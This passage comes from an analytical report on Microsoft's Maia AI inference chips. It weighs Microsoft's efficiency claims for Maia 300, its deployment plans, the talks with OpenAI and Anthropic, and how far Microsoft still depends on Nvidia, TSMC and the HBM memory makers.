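Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a benchmark of Maia 200. The Hot Chips results are useful, particularly because they include the weak attention figure, but Microsoft chose and ran the tests. It also doesn't sell the chip, so reviewers can't buy one to test.

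### The claims for Maia 300

Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The Maia 300 rack has twice as many chips, so the claimed gain is up to about 3.5 times per chip, which is more than the increase in either bandwidth or arithmetic throughput.

The larger memory can explain most of the difference. In the example with one-gigabyte caches, Maia 300 has room for 188 requests, compared with 116 on Maia 200, and reads its whole memory in 16 milliseconds instead of 31. Together these raise output from about 3,800 tokens a second to about 11,750, or 3.1 times, and more compact number formats could account for the rest. Seven times the output per rack is therefore believable for decode, but not for prefill, which is limited by arithmetic capacity, because a rack has only 2.7 times as much of it.

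Microsoft claims the new rack delivers more than 2.5 times the performance per watt, so with seven times the output it would draw up to 2.8 times the power. Where electricity limits the size of a data centre, the 2.5 figure is more useful than the sevenfold one.

Microsoft also expects Maia 300 to produce 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which Deutscher took to mean Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claims. If Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs, and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be more than four times as efficient as those GPUs. Microsoft must have used different GPUs or different workloads for the new comparison. It may have chosen Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, which would be the right comparison for a chip due in 2027.

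Deutscher reports that Maia 300 has the same amount of memory as Rubin but about 20 per cent less bandwidth. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) placed Maia 300 ahead of other cloud companies' chips but behind the GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Maia 300 could still produce more tokens per megawatt than Rubin if it uses sufficiently less power.

Practitioners have questioned the efficiency claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). One problem is that tokens per megawatt depends heavily on how many users share a chip. In the example, Maia 200 generates about 70 tokens a second for one user and 3,800 in total for 116 users. Power use rises far less than output, so the chip can look dozens of times more efficient even though each user's reply arrives at less than half the speed. A fair comparison would have to fix the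 model, number format, prompt length and speed per user.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Microsoft's own *The yield imperative* argues for judging AI infrastructure by its useful output, not by chips and tokens alone. A model that needs twice as many tokens to reach the same answer gives half as many answers per megawatt, even if it produces the same number of tokens per megawatt.

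## How much does Microsoft still depend on Nvidia?

Microsoft still depends on Nvidia to train its models and to supply the customers who rent AI servers from Azure. Maia has started to replace Nvidia's GPUs for inference in Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft wants it to be the main system for that work from 2027. Nobody outside the company can say exactly how much this will reduce its need for Nvidia because, as Peddie points out, Microsoft has not disclosed Maia's share of its AI work by requests, computing power or money.

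### What runs on Maia 200

In January 2026, Maia 200 was running near Des Moines, Iowa, and Microsoft planned to install it next near Phoenix, Arizona, according to IT Brief New Zealand. By October, Microsoft had the chip in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). The chip spread widely in nine months, but its volume is hard to judge because Microsoft does not appear to have published the number of chips.

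The first Maia 200 systems ran new models from Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which develops the company's own MAI models. Microsoft also named GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry, its service for businesses building on AI models, as uses for Maia 200. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, was more careful in October. According to McCallion, he wrote that Maia 200 was already serving Copilot, OpenAI's models and MAI models, and that GitHub Copilot and Foundry would follow by the end of 2026.

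The January list includes Foundry as something Maia 200 supported, but Guthrie's October list includes it as something still to come. The January list probably mixed current uses with intended ones, as Microsoft's list for Maia 100 had done. Guthrie's list is better evidence because it separates them.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced either move by early December, a few weeks before its deadline. GitHub (2026) added two Microsoft models, MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash, to Copilot on 17 November. They are obvious candidates to run on Maia, but their arrival doesn't show which chips they use.

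GitHub Copilot lets programmers choose between models, including Microsoft's own and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft can adapt its own models to Maia whenever it likes, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to adapt Claude. Each programmer who switches from Claude to Microsoft's MAI Code 2 therefore gives Microsoft more work that it could run on its own chips. Price may persuade some of them to switch. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, Aleinikov (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the model offers 96 per cent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 per cent of the cost, but is suspicious of the cost figure.

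### Can customers rent the chips?

Copilot users may be using Maia without knowing it, but Microsoft does not appear to let Azure customers in general rent Maia servers to run their own programs. When Maia 200 launched, Bloomberg reported that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use servers with the chip. Peddie noted in October that Microsoft had named no outside customers.

Microsoft's general-purpose Cobalt processor is much further along than Maia 300. Kishan (2026) reported in *Ignite 2026* that customers, including OpenAI, could rent Cobalt 200 machines in 14 Azure regions. He introduced Maia 300 in the same post and gave Microsoft's expectations for its speed and efficiency.

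Maia chips are hard to rent out because customers bring their own software, often years of code written for Nvidia's chips, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it. *Microsoft's AI Power Play* (Costa, 2026) argues that this software and the variety of customers' work will keep Nvidia central to Azure.

Tuning code for Maia makes it harder for a customer to leave Microsoft, because that code won't run anywhere else, whereas code written for Nvidia's GPUs also runs on other clouds and on the customer's own machines. A cautious customer would therefore want a large discount before writing code for Maia. Adapting a model costs about the same whether it will run on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so Maia is most attractive to a few very large customers.

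### OpenAI's models and chip designs

OpenAI is the easiest of these large model developers for Microsoft to work with. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft can therefore run an OpenAI model on Maia and use it in Copilot without asking OpenAI to become a Maia customer. OpenAI tested and commented on the first Maia chip, and its models now run routinely on Maia.

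The same agreement left Microsoft with rights to OpenAI's data-centre hardware, but not its consumer devices. OpenAI was designing an AI accelerator with the chip company Broadcom. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Satya Nadella said Microsoft had access to all of that work, and would first build the systems for OpenAI and then extend them for its own purposes.

These rights give Microsoft a second way to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, and a partial fallback if a future Maia chip is late. They may be of limited use in the short term, because a chip design is closely tied to its manufacturing process, memory and software. Microsoft can't easily copy a well-designed part of OpenAI's chip into Maia, but it could borrow ideas for a later generation or install OpenAI's chip alongside its own. Microsoft has presented Maia 300 as its own design.

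### The talks with Anthropic

Anthropic would be a more telling customer for Maia, because Microsoft can't choose Anthropic's chips. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, with plans to use Nvidia's systems. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic at the same time.

In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly discussing a deal to rent servers with Maia chips. It was a plausible customer because it badly needed capacity and had experience adapting its models to unfamiliar chips, as it already ran Claude on Google's and Amazon's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork had surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

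On 29 June Anthropic made Claude generally available on Azure, running on Nvidia's GB300 systems (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*). This doesn't mean that the Maia talks failed, because the GB300 systems were part of an earlier plan and adapting Claude to a new chip would have taken more than a few weeks.

Neither company appears to have announced a Maia deal since. In November Anthropic disclosed a further $4.3 billion of capacity from Microsoft, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026). That money could pay for Maia servers, Nvidia servers or both. The sum is small next to the $895.4 billion of commitments in Anthropic's filings earlier that month, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

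A Maia deal with Anthropic would be the best outside evidence so far that the chip is worth its price, because Anthropic can compare it with three rival chips and has no reason to protect Microsoft's reputation. But Anthropic is so short of computing capacity that it might accept a chip it would otherwise turn down.

### What several gigawatts would mean

On 12 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it would deploy several gigawatts of Maia systems, starting in 2027. It intends Maia to become the "primary AI inference system for Microsoft products and services", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026). That description does not cover training or the servers that Azure rents out.

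Data-centre companies often measure their plans in electricity because power limits how many chips they can run. A rack of 96 Maia 300 chips uses 167 kilowatts, so one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) can run about 6,000 racks, or 575,000 chips. If cooling and power conversion add a fifth to the racks' consumption, one gigawatt from the grid can run about 5,000 racks, or 480,000 chips.

Reports differ widely on how many chips Microsoft will install. In August, The Information reported a figure of more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips for 2027. Two months later, *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reported a plan for more than a million chips by 2027.

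Nadella said in January 2026 that Microsoft had added nearly one gigawatt of data-centre capacity in a single quarter. At that pace, it would add about four gigawatts a year. The last column of the table shows the share of that yearly capacity the Maia racks would use, leaving out cooling and other overheads.

| Maia 300 chips | Racks | Rack power | Share of 4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3,100 | 0.5 GW | 13% |
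| 575,000 | 6,000 | 1 GW | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 1.7 GW | 43% |
| 1,150,000 | 12,000 | 2 GW | 50% |

The lower figure of 300,000 chips is more believable for 2027, the first year of production, because a million would be more than three times what Microsoft was seeking from TSMC in August. But a million chips would draw about two gigawatts including overheads, which fits "several gigawatts" much better than 300,000 does. Kitson's figure may therefore describe the whole deployment that begins in 2027, or Microsoft may have secured far more capacity since August.

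The shares in the table are rough. Microsoft may build faster in 2027 than it did in late 2025. Some of its new capacity is also for ordinary computing, so Maia's share of the AI capacity would be higher. The shares cover only new equipment. The Nvidia GPUs Microsoft already owns will keep working for years, so Maia's share of the whole fleet will rise more slowly.

But 300,000 chips could be enough to make Maia the main system for Copilot. Microsoft has not published how much computing its own products use, so it could meet its goal while Nvidia still supplied most of Azure's accelerators.

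### What Microsoft still buys

Microsoft's executives have consistently said they will buy from several suppliers. Nadella said after the Maia 200 launch that the company would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD, and that being able to make its own chips didn't mean using only those. IT Pro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* likewise described Maia as a supplement to Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and noted that Google already did most of its core AI work on its own chips. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had been more ambitious in October 2025, when he agreed that the long-term aim was to use mainly Microsoft chips in its data centres.

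Microsoft's purchases so far are closer to Nadella's position. Microsoft doesn't publish what it spends with each chip supplier, but some contracts show the scale. In October 2025 Nscale, a British cloud company, announced an agreement to provide Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. According to Kitson, a rack of 72 GB300s draws 142 kilowatts, so the GPUs in this one contract would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The 300,000 Maia chips that Microsoft wanted for all of 2027 would draw only about a third more.

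Contracts like this also make Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia harder to see. Nscale buys the GPUs and Microsoft pays to use them, so they may not appear in a count of the chips Microsoft buys. In January 2026, the month it launched Maia 200, Microsoft was also promoting Azure's readiness for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of systems.

AMD has a smaller role. Since 2024, Microsoft has rented out servers with AMD's MI300X accelerator, which gives customers an alternative to Nvidia that is also available elsewhere. Microsoft also buys AMD's general-purpose processors, and in November Kishan announced new Azure machines that use the latest ones. Those processors support AI services but don't replace GPUs.

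Maia could save Microsoft money even on the Nvidia GPUs it still buys, since a buyer with an alternative can negotiate harder. But Microsoft has little leverage while other companies are waiting to buy every GPU Nvidia can make, because Nvidia can sell to them instead.

### Why training stays on Nvidia

Microsoft has no training chip of its own to replace Nvidia's. It dropped the one it had planned, and Maia 200 and Maia 300 are for inference. Training also needs software that can keep thousands of chips working on the same model for weeks, and Nvidia's software has been used at that scale for years.

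Maia does help make new models, however. Microsoft's Superintelligence team planned to use Maia 200 for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure*. Synthetic data is text that one model writes, through ordinary inference, to train another.

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training. The model first writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, then sends the new weights back for another round. Writing the attempts can take much of the computing time, especially when each one is thousands of tokens long. Maia can do that part while Nvidia's GPUs adjust the weights.

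Splitting the work between Maia and the GPUs can make learning unstable. The two kinds of chip round numbers differently, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities on each. The training system may then miscalculate how likely the model was to write a given attempt. Engineers can correct for this, but they have to check it for each new model.

### The suppliers that remain

Moving work from Nvidia to Maia changes who designs the chip and who profits from it, but does much less to change who makes it. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's GPUs and the computing parts of Maia 300, so a long interruption at TSMC would stop production of both. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Maia 300, according to Kitson, needs that process only for the parts that move data, so the two chips compete only partly for the same production lines. For Maia 300's computing parts, which use the 2-nanometre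 process, Microsoft will have to compete for capacity with companies that make phone and computer processors.

Memory is a similar constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. Each Maia 300 needs eight stacks of the newest kind, HBM4, so a gigawatt of racks needs about 4.6 million stacks. If HBM4 runs short, Microsoft will compete for it with Nvidia, which needs it for Rubin, buys far more and can probably get better terms.
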